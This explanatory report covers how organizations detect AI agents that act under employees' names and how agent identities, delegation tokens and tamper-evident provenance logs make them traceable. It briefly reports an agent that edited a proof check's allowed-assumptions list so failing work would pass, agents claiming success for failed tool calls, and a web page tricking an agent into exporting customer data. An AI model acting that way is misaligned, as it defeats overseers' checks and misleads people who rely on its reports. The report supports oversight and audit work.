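# Detecting undisclosed AI agents inside organizational systems

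## How an agent comes to act under a person's name

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions that tools carry out. Companies and their employees use agents to write and commit code, answer email, close support tickets and prepare payments. The systems that receive this work normally log each action under an account, so an agent with its own account appears under its own name. An agent that works through an employee's account appears as the employee, so someone reading the log later cannot directly tell that software sent the message or filled in the invoice. An agent is undisclosed when its actions reach a system without any reliable sign that an agent performed them.

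Detecting undisclosed agents draws on several older fields. Security teams have long searched for unapproved software, which they call shadow IT. Specialists in identity management decide which accounts exist and what each may do. Researchers who study code repositories were distinguishing bots from people well before language models could program. Detection matters most when an organization must be able to prove who did something, such as who made a payment or released a health record.

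### What counts as an agent

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on Windows computers, gives a three-part test for identifying an agent. An agent uses a language model, either over the network or on the same machine. It runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions. It also has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser.

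*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that coding agents follow. The program sends the model a task and checks the reply for tool requests. It may ask the user's permission before using a sensitive tool. It then runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating these steps until the task is complete. Some agents then commit the changes to the repository themselves.

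A chatbot without tools fails the last part of the test because it only returns text. If a person pastes that text into an email, the person sends the email. A scheduled script has tools but no model, and runs the same commands every night whether or not they still make sense. Ordinary bots also follow fixed rules. Dependabot, for instance, proposes updates to the outside packages that a software project relies on. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, point out that such bots have predictable schedules, change few kinds of file and write messages from templates, while agents produce varied work under human-looking identities. An agent can be just a few dozen lines of Python that call a model in a loop and run the commands it returns.

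An agent can act under a person's name however closely that person supervises it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The log entry can be identical whether an employee approved each step of the agent's work or was away from their desk, so evidence that an agent acted does not show that a human failed to check.

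### Seven routes into a system

What a log shows depends mostly on whose credential the agent carries.

| Route | What the receiving system's log shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own registered account | The agent's account | Who set the task, unless the log records that too |
| A shared service account or key | The account or key | Which of its holders, human or software, used it |
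| An employee's access token | The employee, sometimes with the application's name | Whether the employee or an agent presented the token |
| A program on the employee's laptop | The employee, at the usual machine | Whether the employee or the program issued the command |
| A browser session already logged in | The employee's session | Whether a hand or a program clicked |
| A supplier's agent | The supplier's application, or the employee who uses it | Whether a model or a fixed rule chose the action |
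| An outside contributor's agent | The contributor's account | Which tools the contributor used |

Only the first route records the agent as the actor in the log, and it can account for a small share of the agent's activity. Khosravani and Mockus searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories. In its October 2025 edition, they found 850,157 commits (recorded changes to code) with some sign of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A search for the agent's own account finds 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The rest credited the agent only in the commit message.

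A static key or bearer token does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can present it, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An entry under a shared key therefore shows only that whoever or whatever made it had the key. Sharing was common in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. It found that 43% of organizations ran agents on shared service accounts and 31% let them operate under human users' identities, while 52% used workload identities, which belong to software. Aembit, a company that sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

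An agent running on an employee's laptop usually inherits the employee's access. Specialists call this impersonation when the credential identifies only the user to the receiving system; under delegation, the credential names both the user and the agent. "Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE" (2026) describes a mathematics project that used agents to write a computer-checked proof. Language-model sessions produced all 2,778 commits, but Git, the version-control program, attributed 2,314 of them to human accounts. Only 324 of those 2,314 carried a line naming an agent as co-author, so the other 1,990, or 72% of all commits, look like human work. This happened because early agent sessions ran in the developers' own terminals and used each machine's default Git credentials. The team set up separate bot identities only later.

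A browser agent can work inside an employee's session without handling a password if the employee has already logged in and passed any second check. Canale and Soulis list agentic browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet, and AI browser extensions among their nine classes of agent.

The last two routes start on machines that the organization does not control. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed leaders at 27 Australian operators of critical infrastructure. Several described vendors switching on AI features in software that the operator had already approved, without a new risk assessment. When such a feature is an agent, it runs on the supplier's servers and leaves nothing to find on the employee's laptop. The other route is through outside contributors, and even when they disclose an agent, the project may lose the record. OpenAI's agent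 Codex accounts for 814,522 pull requests (proposed changes) in one dataset but only 843 commits in the archive that Khosravani and Mockus searched. They attribute the gap to squash merging, which combines a proposal's commits into one and erases the agent's credit.

### Did an agent act, which one, and for whom

An investigator who finds a suspicious entry needs separate evidence to establish whether an agent acted, which agent it was, and who is responsible. A co-author line or process activity characteristic of an agent can help show whether an agent acted. Identifying the agent requires an identifier unique to it. The responsible party is the human or organization on whose authority the agent acted, and only a record of that authority can establish who that is.

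In practice, knowing one of these answers may not reveal the others. In the mathematics project, the team has stated that agents wrote everything, and Git records a human account for most commits, but the commit metadata does not identify the agent behind any of the 1,990 unmarked ones. With a shared service account, the operator may be sure that software acted but have no idea who started it. Even an explicit co-author line does not establish whether the agent wrote the commit. When Khosravani and Mockus checked such commits by hand, they had to separate those that the agent wrote from those that a person wrote with the agent credited as a helper.

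The absence of an agent's signature is weak evidence that a person wrote a commit. *Agent or Human?* (2026), a study of commits without signatures, recommends treating signature counts as a lower bound on agent activity. A "human" label in such a count means only that nobody recognized a trace of an agent. According to the study, detector scores can help decide which commits to review first, but only disclosure identifies the ones an agent wrote.

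Most undisclosed agents are probably just unlabeled, like those in the mathematics project, and changing their settings would fix this. Canale and Soulis expect the most common case by far to be a well-meaning employee who installs a tool to work faster and may not know that a policy exists. Other users hide their agents deliberately. They can rename the program, run it in a virtual machine or route its traffic through an obscure domain, and Canale and Soulis concede that a determined user with administrator rights can evade a detector on the laptop. Robbes and colleagues note that users can also switch off every trace that coding agents leave in commits. Doing so is weaker evidence of concealment, because a user may only want to keep the project history tidy.

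An agent can also act against its owner's wishes, and then labels are little help. On May 20, 2026, an agent in the mathematics project was repairing a change that had failed an automatic check for unfinished proofs. It edited the check's list of permitted assumptions so that the change would pass. An audit caught the edit 14 minutes later, before it reached the main branch. A perfect identity record would have shown which agent made the edit, but somebody still had to look at what the agent had done. The owner of such an agent may also sincerely deny knowing about its actions.

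### How common unreported use is

Many figures count AI tools of every kind, including chatbots. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a survey commissioned by a vendor of identity software, found that 52% of 492 knowledge workers had used AI tools without approval, while 90% of 292 executives were confident they could see which tools their organization used. Every worker in that sample had used AI in the previous three months, which raises the 52% figure. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports on a survey of 6,000 employees of large organizations by Lenovo, which sells computers. More than 70% used AI tools weekly, up to a third of them without oversight from the IT department.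 None of these figures measures how many people let an agent act inside company systems.

The Australian interviews, held between December 2025 and April 2026, distinguished unapproved chatbot use from unapproved agents. At 26 of the 27 organizations, participants described unapproved chatbot use as common. They reported no evidence of unapproved agents. This is weak evidence that agents were absent, because the participants were mostly senior staff describing what they could see, and an organization that cannot detect agents will report none.

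Vendor-financed surveys of security staff report very different results. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), in a survey paid for by the agent-security company Token Security, found that 82% of 418 respondents had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, 41% more than once, although 68% had high confidence in their visibility. In the survey for Aembit, 68% of organizations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software vendor AvePoint, reports lower numbers, with 21.1% of organizations unable to account for unsanctioned agents and 17.6% unable to determine whether staff used unsanctioned AI tools. The sponsors sell products for the problem being measured, and the questions differ too much to average the answers.

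Microsoft (2026) announced in February that 29% of employees had used unsanctioned agents for work. This widely cited figure comes from Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, which draws on a survey of 1,725 data security leaders in July and August 2025. It reflects what security managers reported about their staff, so it should not be cited as a survey of employees.

Direct measurements of agents exist mainly for code. Robbes and colleagues estimate that between 22.2% and 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted a coding agent by February 2026. Khosravani and Mockus looked at projects with at least one agent commit and found that agents' share of activity, excluding ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. For company machines, the best count that Canale and Soulis found comes from a vendor, which reported that across nearly 10,000 developer environments, 50.8% of developers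 had installed at least one server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Installing a server doesn't show that a developer used it, and the repository studies count only agents that leave a trace. Counting marks in the mathematics project would have found only 28.4% of the agents' commits. This is one unusual project, so its figure is not a basis for scaling up the others, but it shows how far a count of traces can fall short. No comparable measurement exists for email, ticketing or finance.

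### Measuring a detector

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 commits from projects like those Khosravani and Mockus measured in March 2026, agents made 6.7% of the commits, which is the base rate. A hypothetical detector flags 80% of the agent commits and wrongly flags 10% of the human ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 536 | 134 | 670 |
| Human commits | 933 | 8,397 | 9,330 |
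| Total | 1,469 | 8,531 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of agent commits that the detector flags, here 536 of 670, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of human commits that it flags, 933 of 9,330, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged commits that agents made, 536 of 1,469, or 36%, so nearly two in three flagged commits would be a person's own work. At December's base rate of 1.6%, the same detector would have a precision of 12%.

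Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, ROC AUC, is the chance that a random agent commit scores above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. ROC AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector can have a high ROC AUC and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

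## Giving each agent its own identity

Even a good detector mistakes some people for agents, so an organization is better off when its records name the agent from the start. To do this, the organization needs to issue each agent its own identifier and credential and tie them to a responsible person. Most of the technology for this already exists. People disagree more about what the identifier should refer to, because an agent involves a program, a running copy of that program, a model and somebody it acts for.

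### How a system learns who is calling

A finance service that receives a request has to separately authenticate the caller (establish who it is) and authorize the request (decide whether that caller may make it). Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software sent a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it. A service can also check an agent's authority without learning which person granted it.

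A caller normally claims an account by presenting a credential. The simplest credentials are secrets, such as passwords and API keys, which work for anyone who copies them. According to NIST, API keys also tend to give broad access to a service, with no way to limit an agent to particular kinds of request, and people often leave them readable in configuration files and logs.

Access tokens are more precise. Under OAuth, a popular standard for letting applications use a person's account, an authorization server checks the person's login and issues a token, which the application shows the service instead of a password. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens, short lists of named fields signed by the server. The signature lets the finance service confirm who issued the token and that nobody has altered it, but not who is presenting it. Anyone holding a bearer token can use it, so its main protection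 against theft is a short lifetime.

A certificate ties a name to a public key. The caller proves it holds the matching private key by signing fresh data each time it connects, so a thief who copies only the certificate cannot use it to impersonate the caller.

None of these credentials shows by itself whether a person or a program is using it.

### Impersonation and delegation

Since January 2020, well before the current agents, OAuth has had a way to show a service that an agent is acting for a user. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. The new token can allow either impersonation, in which the service sees only the user, or delegation, in which it also sees the agent.

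Whether the new token allows delegation or only impersonation depends on what the program sends to the authorization server. The program must send a subject token, which represents the person it wants to act for, and may also send an actor token, which represents the program itself. Without an actor token, only impersonation is possible. If the program sends both, the server can issue a token that names both parties, although the standard leaves that choice to the server's policy. The subject token can also contain a field called "may_act", which names a party allowed to act for the person. The server can use this field to reject an agent without that permission.

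Suppose Alice has an agent that reads her receipts and files expense claims with her company's finance service. The agent sends only Alice's subject token and receives this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://finance.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "scope": "claims:submit",
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token (the audience), the subject, the permitted action and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. When the agent files a claim, the finance service might log this:

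```text
10:02:17  claim 4471 submitted  sub=alice@example.com
```

This line is good evidence that someone or something presented a valid token for Alice, but it can't show whether that was Alice, her agent or a thief. The authorization server may have its own record of the exchange, although RFC 8693 doesn't require anyone to know that impersonation is taking place. Some tokens also include a "client_id" field, which names the application that requested the token. That helps if only the agent uses the application, but if Alice also files claims by hand through it, the field is the same for both.

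Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a security blog post, describes a worse case in which a malicious web page tricks an agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m. In the logs, this looks like a legitimate export by a legitimate employee.

Now suppose the expense agent has a credential of its own and sends it as the actor token. The new token has one more field:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
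  "aud": "https://finance.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "expense-agent@example.com" },
  "scope": "claims:submit",
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

```text
10:02:17  claim 4471 submitted  sub=alice@example.com  act=expense-agent@example.com
```

The log line now shows that the company's authorization server issued a token for the expense agent to act on Alice's behalf. An investigator knows which agent to examine, and an administrator can suspend it without locking Alice out. This works only if the finance service writes the "act" field to its log.

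The line doesn't establish whether Alice asked for this particular claim, whether the amount is right, or whether a thief copied the token, which is still a bearer token. The "act" field also doesn't establish that the actor is an AI agent. The actor in RFC 8693's own example has an administrator's address, and a fixed script would look the same as an agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft from April 2026, proposes a field, "sub_profile", that would classify the actor in machine-readable form. It also keeps the application, the person and the actor in separate fields, because deployments currently represent actors inconsistently, using their own conventions.

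In the last version of the example, the expense agent passes the approved claim to a second agent that arranges reimbursement. The reimbursement agent exchanges the token it received for a new one:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://finance.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reimbursement-agent@example.com",
    "act": { "sub": "expense-agent@example.com" }
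  },
  "scope": "payments:prepare",
  "exp": 1796465400
}
```

```text
10:06:40  payment 982 prepared  sub=alice@example.com  act=reimbursement-agent@example.com  prior=expense-agent@example.com
```

The outer "act" names the current actor and the inner one names the agent before it, so an investigator can trace the payment back through both agents to Alice. Under the standard, however, the finance service may consider only the main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the payment. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so a service that follows the standard cannot refuse a payment merely because a suspect agent appears earlier in the chain.

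The chain also omits any agent that uses another agent's token instead of exchanging it for its own. If the expense agent hands its token to the reimbursement agent, the reimbursement agent impersonates it, and the log names only the expense agent. Canceling Alice's original token might not cancel the one that the reimbursement agent holds, because RFC 8693 treats an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one.

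### Certificates and keys for running software

The expense agent must prove its own identity before it can obtain an actor token. If it does so with a static secret in a configuration file, anyone who copies the file can pose as the agent.

One alternative is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the standards that could identify agents, together with SPIRE, software that implements it. An administrator first registers a description of the agent, such as which container image it starts from and which system account it runs under. When the agent requests an identity, SPIRE checks the running program against that description. If they match, the agent receives a short-lived certificate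 containing its name, so nobody has to store a password for it.

This works well on servers the company controls, but less well on Alice's laptop, where an agent she starts normally runs under her user account, like her browser and email program. NIST notes that local agents are hard to manage from a central registry and that they encourage people to keep static credentials in local files. It recommends running such agents in a hardened environment or a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container.

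A certificate can identify the agent when it connects, but a bearer token issued later is still easy to steal. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) addresses this by tying the token to a pair of keys that the agent generates. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the time and the address it is calling. The finance service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the private key.

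In the expense example, DPoP would make the delegated log line stronger evidence, because whatever filed the claim must have been able to use the private key behind the token. It would help much less with the line that names only Alice, because an agent on her laptop that can use her key passes the same check as she does.

### What the identifier refers to

OAuth's identifiers for applications don't clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it. Flanagan reports that participants discussed this old ambiguity at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth. The ambiguity matters more with agents. If two copies of the expense agent are running and one has read a malicious invoice, an investigator needs to know which copy filed a claim. An agent may also start subagents, and Flanagan asks what a service needs to know about those.

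Academic proposals mostly favor identifying each agent instance. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a paper from January 2024, proposes that the deployer (the company running the agent) attach identifiers to certain outputs, such as purchases. Under this proposal, a unique identifier could link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. An attached "agent card" would hold further information.

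*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) explicitly assigns IDs to instances of AI systems, such as a particular chat session with the model Claude 3. The paper compares this with aviation, where an ID identifies one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other aircraft of its class. Chan considers IDs most warranted where AI systems could have a large impact, such as when they make financial transactions or contact real people.

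A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), compares agent IDs to the process IDs in an operating system, which allow an administrator to monitor and restrict one program at a time. It also notes that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users, and that an ID that depends on a certificate authority inherits that authority's security problems.

Instance identifiers take more work to manage. Many agents exist only for one task, and NIST warns that not every organization realizes that such an agent's credentials should be equally short-lived. The company would also have to keep a record of each identifier after its agent is gone, so that investigators can trace the identifiers they find in logs.

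The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in across services, has concentrated on delegation. Its white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), treats delegated authority and identities for agents as open long-term questions. Darinor reports that the paper calls for agents to act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users. In a later filing to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) said the underlying identity infrastructure was still maturing and warned of a gap between what people expect from it and what organizations have implemented.

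Companies that sell identity systems are building registries that list agents the way a staff directory lists employees. According to NIST, these products can also manage agents' credentials and delegated rights. Companies use a standard called SCIM to create and remove accounts across many systems, and Booth and colleagues suggest it as one way to do the same for agents. A company could then remove an employee's agents from every connected system on the day the employee leaves. Atsign, a vendor that commented under NIST's post, describes a design in which each agent creates its own key on the machine where it runs. In this design, each agent also gets a name under the person it works for, so the log shows that it is acting on that person's authority.

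These mechanisms bind different things together:

| Mechanism | Software | Running instance | Model | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | No | No | No | No |
| Token with "sub" only | Sometimes, through "client_id" | No | No | Names the user, who may not have acted |
| Token with "sub" and "act" | Yes, if the actor is registered software | Only if each instance has its own identifier | No | Names the user the agent acts for |
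| SPIFFE certificate | Yes, after inspecting the program | Only if each copy gets its own name | No | No |
| DPoP | No | Whichever program can use the key | No | Whoever the token names |
| Registry entry | Yes | Only if the registry lists instances | If the owner declares it | Yes, if the entry lists an owner |
| Instance ID with an agent card | Through the card | Yes | Through the card | If the ID or card includes it |

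The model is the hardest to verify. It usually runs on another company's servers, where SPIRE cannot inspect it, and the agent's owner can often switch models by changing a setting. A registry entry or agent card shows which model somebody declared, but doesn't prove which model produced the action.

The column for the responsible person may also be incomplete. The delegated token names Alice, but the IT department may have built the expense agent and given it faulty instructions. Flanagan raises the same problem with an agent that exceeds its user's travel budget. Deciding who should bear the cost would require knowing which parties were involved, what authority each had and what each did. A more detailed identifier would help, although Flanagan worries that it could also let services link a person's activities across unrelated settings.

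No standard for agent identity has become dominant yet. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals for authorizing agents, both called AAuth. One extends OAuth, and the other has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. An IETF workload identity group is developing a third approach, the AI Identity Management System. A company that adopts one of these now may have to change it later, whereas RFC 8693 is already a published standard.

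### The NIST project

The US government's main effort to turn these standards into practical advice began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which NIST opened for comment from February 5 to April 2, 2026. The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The project's proposed aims include helping access-control systems distinguish agents from people, linking agents to specific users, and linking logged actions to the software that took them.

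Many of the paper's questions remain unsettled, including whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or change with each task, and whether an identity should depend on particular hardware or software. Another is how an organization can bind an agent's action to a human's authorization so that neither party can credibly deny it later (non-repudiation). The proposed project would initially cover agents inside enterprises, where the organization has more control, but not external agents from untrusted sources.

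The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session by one of the paper's authors (Galluzzo, 2026). In one response, astral100 (2026) accepted the focus on enterprise standards but asked NIST to add decentralized identifiers, which suit open networks where no single company runs the directory. 1Password, which sells password-management software, argued that authentication and authorization for agents need to adapt in real time as the agents' behavior changes.

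Responses to a separate NIST inquiry into securing AI agents show more agreement. According to a summary by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), Okta, Cloudflare, the OpenID Foundation and others favored unique, verifiable credentials for agents, with limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Respondents generally regarded NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these companies sell identity products, so their support for agent credentials is unsurprising.

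In August, NIST published a post about common mistakes, drawing on comments on the concept paper. The first mistake listed is credential sharing, which undermines non-repudiation. According to the post, running agents under local user accounts causes the same problem.

The post also casts doubt on asking a human to approve each action. People who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Attackers have exploited this habit by flooding victims with login prompts until they accept one. A record of Alice's approval therefore proves only that somebody clicked, which may be much less than an auditor wants. Some agents can also ask their user for more information in the middle of a task. If an agent asks Alice for her password and she supplies it, the agent can impersonate her again instead of acting under delegated authority.

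On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. A second post in the agent series, Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on October 27. The demonstration has not yet appeared. In a November session, Galluzzo still described it as planned, and the NCCoE project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". It also announces a summary of the comments, and NCCoE is accepting feedback on a rolling basis.

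The government has the same problem. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Agents that nobody registers

One objection to giving each agent its own identity is that a registry contains only the agents somebody chose to register. An employee who wants to hide an agent can leave it out, and an attacker will, so the registry would list the agents that nobody was worried about.

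Canale and Soulis expect most unapproved agents to belong to well-meaning employees. If they are right, the objection is weaker for ordinary workplace use, because these employees will probably register their agents if doing so is easy. NIST similarly concludes that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure option is also the easy one.

Registering the legitimate agents doesn't by itself make the others stand out, though supporters of registration might argue that it does. In the earlier hypothetical sample of 10,000 commits, the detector had a precision of 36%. Suppose the owners of agents responsible for 500 of the 670 agent commits now register them. That leaves 9,500 commits under human accounts, of which agents made 170. The same detector flags 136 of those and still flags 933 human commits, so its precision falls to 13%. The company benefits from having far fewer unexplained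 agent commits, but each remaining accusation is less reliable. The agents that stay hidden may also be the ones whose owners are trying hardest to hide them.

Unregistered agents stand out only if they can't use someone else's credential. The finance service could reject any API request whose token lacks an "act" field naming a registered agent. For this to work, the authorization server would have to refuse token exchanges that lack an actor token, and the company would have to withdraw its old shared keys. An unregistered agent's API requests would then fail, giving investigators a definite lead without a behavioral detector.

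How much separate identities help depends on how an agent gets access. They will probably help most with shared service accounts and loose access tokens, because the company controls the servers that accept them. Many organizations run agents on shared accounts, so closing this route could matter a good deal. Agents that run as programs on laptops are harder to control. The company can require them to run in a sandbox with a separate account, but it also has to stop employees from starting them anywhere else.

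Browser sessions are the largest gap inside the company. An agent using Alice's browser can act through her session, however strong the credential she logged in with, because the browser can use any key that protects the session. For a few important actions, such as releasing a large payment, the company could require her to touch a hardware key each time. This makes it hard for an agent to take those actions alone, but requiring it for routine work would be tiresome and would soon lead to the careless approvals that NIST describes. Some agents sign their web requests, but this identifies only agents whose makers cooperate.

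A company can decide how its employees' agents log in, but it has little say over an agent that logs in with a customer's password. NIST acknowledges that businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking at agent credentials that would be bound to the user's identity, but NIST says this work is still in its early phases.

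## Keeping logs that show who acted

Giving an agent its own identity achieves little if the systems it uses don't log that identity. A provenance log records which actor took each action, on whose authority and in which session. The log needs enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct an action months later, and someone other than the agent has to keep it.

### What each record contains

Each record includes the responsible person, the agent and its version, and the session (one continuous run of the agent). The version matters because new instructions or tools can change what an agent does. The record also includes the authority the agent was using, such as a token or grant, and any approval a person gave.

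The rest of the record describes the tool call and its result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents, lists the chosen tool, the format of its inputs, the argument values, the result and the later steps that used the result. The argument values are easy to overlook, but the account number can determine whether a call to "prepare_payment" is routine or fraudulent.

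The log has to get a tool call's result from a source other than the agent's own summary, because agents sometimes report success when a call failed or never ran. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a recorder outside the agent's process that distinguishes calls rejected before they ran from calls that ran and failed, since only the latter could have changed anything.

In its concept paper on agent identity, NIST asks how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, interpret intent narrowly, as the tool and arguments the model proposed. They leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because providers may forbid customers to log it. Their record also includes the policy checks that ran, the sources the agent had read and hashes (digital fingerprints)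 of its code.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched plain text logs for a particular policy check and got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search on the structured field returned only the correct record. The team wrote both the incident and the queries, so the gap may be smaller in real investigations.

### One invoice in four systems

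Suppose Alice's company has an agent that handles suppliers' invoices. It reads an email with an invoice for €4,800, in which the supplier also says it has changed banks. The agent opens a ticket about the change. It then edits "payees.yaml", the configuration file that holds suppliers' account numbers, and prepares the payment. Ordinary logs in the four systems might contain this:

```text
mail      09:14:02  message 8841 read      user=alice@example.com  client=invoice-agent
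tickets   09:14:20  ticket 3107 opened     user=alice@example.com
config    09:15:05  payees.yaml changed    user=alice@example.com
payments  09:15:31  payment 1207 prepared  user=finance-service
```

The logs stop identifying the agent at the second step. The mail system logged the name of the application that connected, but the agent opened the ticket with an API key that Alice had created for herself, so the ticketing system recorded only her. The agent changed the file with the Git credentials on her machine. The payment record doesn't identify Alice either, because the agent used a service account that several programs share.

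If the email was fraudulent, these logs make Alice look like the person who redirected the money. The times suggest that one process took all four actions, but she could have been working on tickets herself at 09:14, and nothing connects the payment to her or to the email.

Now suppose the agent has its own identity and uses delegation tokens, and each system keeps provenance records:

| Field | Mail | Tickets | Configuration | Payments |
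|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | inv-7f3a | inv-7f3a | inv-7f3a | inv-7f3a |
| Responsible person | Alice | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Agent and version | invoice-agent 2.3 | invoice-agent 2.3 | invoice-agent 2.3 | invoice-agent 2.3 |
| Session | s-51 | s-51 | s-51 | s-51 |
| Authority | Grant 201: read invoices | Grant 202: open tickets | Grant 203: edit payees | Grant 204: prepare payments |
| Tool call | Read message 8841 | Open ticket on supplier's new account | Set supplier's account to one ending 4471 | Prepare €4,800 to account ending 4471 |
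| Approval | Not required | Not required | Alice, 09:14:58, for this account number | Not required before release |
| Result | Message returned | Ticket 3107 | File changed | Payment 1207, awaiting release |

An investigator can now trace the payment back to message 8841 and check whether the same agent handled other emails from that sender. The records also show that Alice's account approved the new number seven seconds before the change, but not whether she compared the number with anything.

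The order of events doesn't prove that the email caused the change. The evidence would be stronger if the configuration record also listed the email, identified by its hash, among the sources the agent had read, as Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend.

### Carrying one identifier between systems

The value "inv-7f3a" is a correlation identifier. The software that starts the task generates it and attaches it to each request. Every service writes it to its own log and copies it into any request it makes to another service. OpenTelemetry, a common open standard for tracing software, works this way and records each step as a "span" within a larger trace. The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (May 2026) proposes sending audit information alongside ordinary web requests in the same way.

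Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* advises customers to pass correlation identifiers in messages between agents. When one agent takes on another's role directly, it recommends putting the parent agent's identifier in the session name so that the chain is visible in the log. Because the tags marking an account as an agent don't appear in every log event, it recommends searching for agent accounts by a fixed naming pattern instead.

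Some systems won't carry the identifier. The supplier's email existed before the trace began, so the mail record has to use the message's own number. An outside payment service may ignore an identifier it doesn't recognize, in which case the company can log the payment number next to the trace. The commit that changes the configuration file can link to the session log.

A correlation identifier isn't a credential. Any program that has seen one can attach it to an unrelated request, so it is reliable only alongside an authenticated agent identity. A missing identifier can also leave an auditor permanently unable to tell whether an action was approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which an agent's log entry for an email has no correlation identifier, and the company has lost that hour of the authorization server's log. An auditor who finds no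 record of approval therefore can't conclude that nobody approved the email.

### Making later changes visible

An administrator, or an attacker with an administrator's access, could edit the account number in the configuration record after the fraud came to light. Hash chaining makes such an edit detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. In the version described by *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, the software computes each record's hash from the previous hash, the record's position and its contents:

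```text
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n-1), n, record(n) )
```

If the four invoice records form one chain and someone changes the third, its recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one. The attacker can replace the stored hash, but the fourth record's hash depends on the old value, so hiding the edit requires recomputing every later hash too.

Someone who controls the whole database can do that. The usual protection is to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the database's administrators can't alter, such as write-once storage. A rewritten chain then won't match the copy.

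The last record can also be altered without detection, since no later hash depends on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Chaining alone detected nine of the edits and missed the one to the final event. To detect that edit too, they sealed events in batches of 100 with a Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then repeatedly pairs and hashes the results until one root hash represents the whole batch. A Merkle tree also lets a company prove that a payment record belongs to a batch by disclosing about seven hashes, without revealing the other 99 records.

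If a company publishes the root hashes of its logs on a blockchain, outsiders can detect whether it shows different histories to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They consider it worthwhile mainly when organizations in a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral record keeper. They say a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits.

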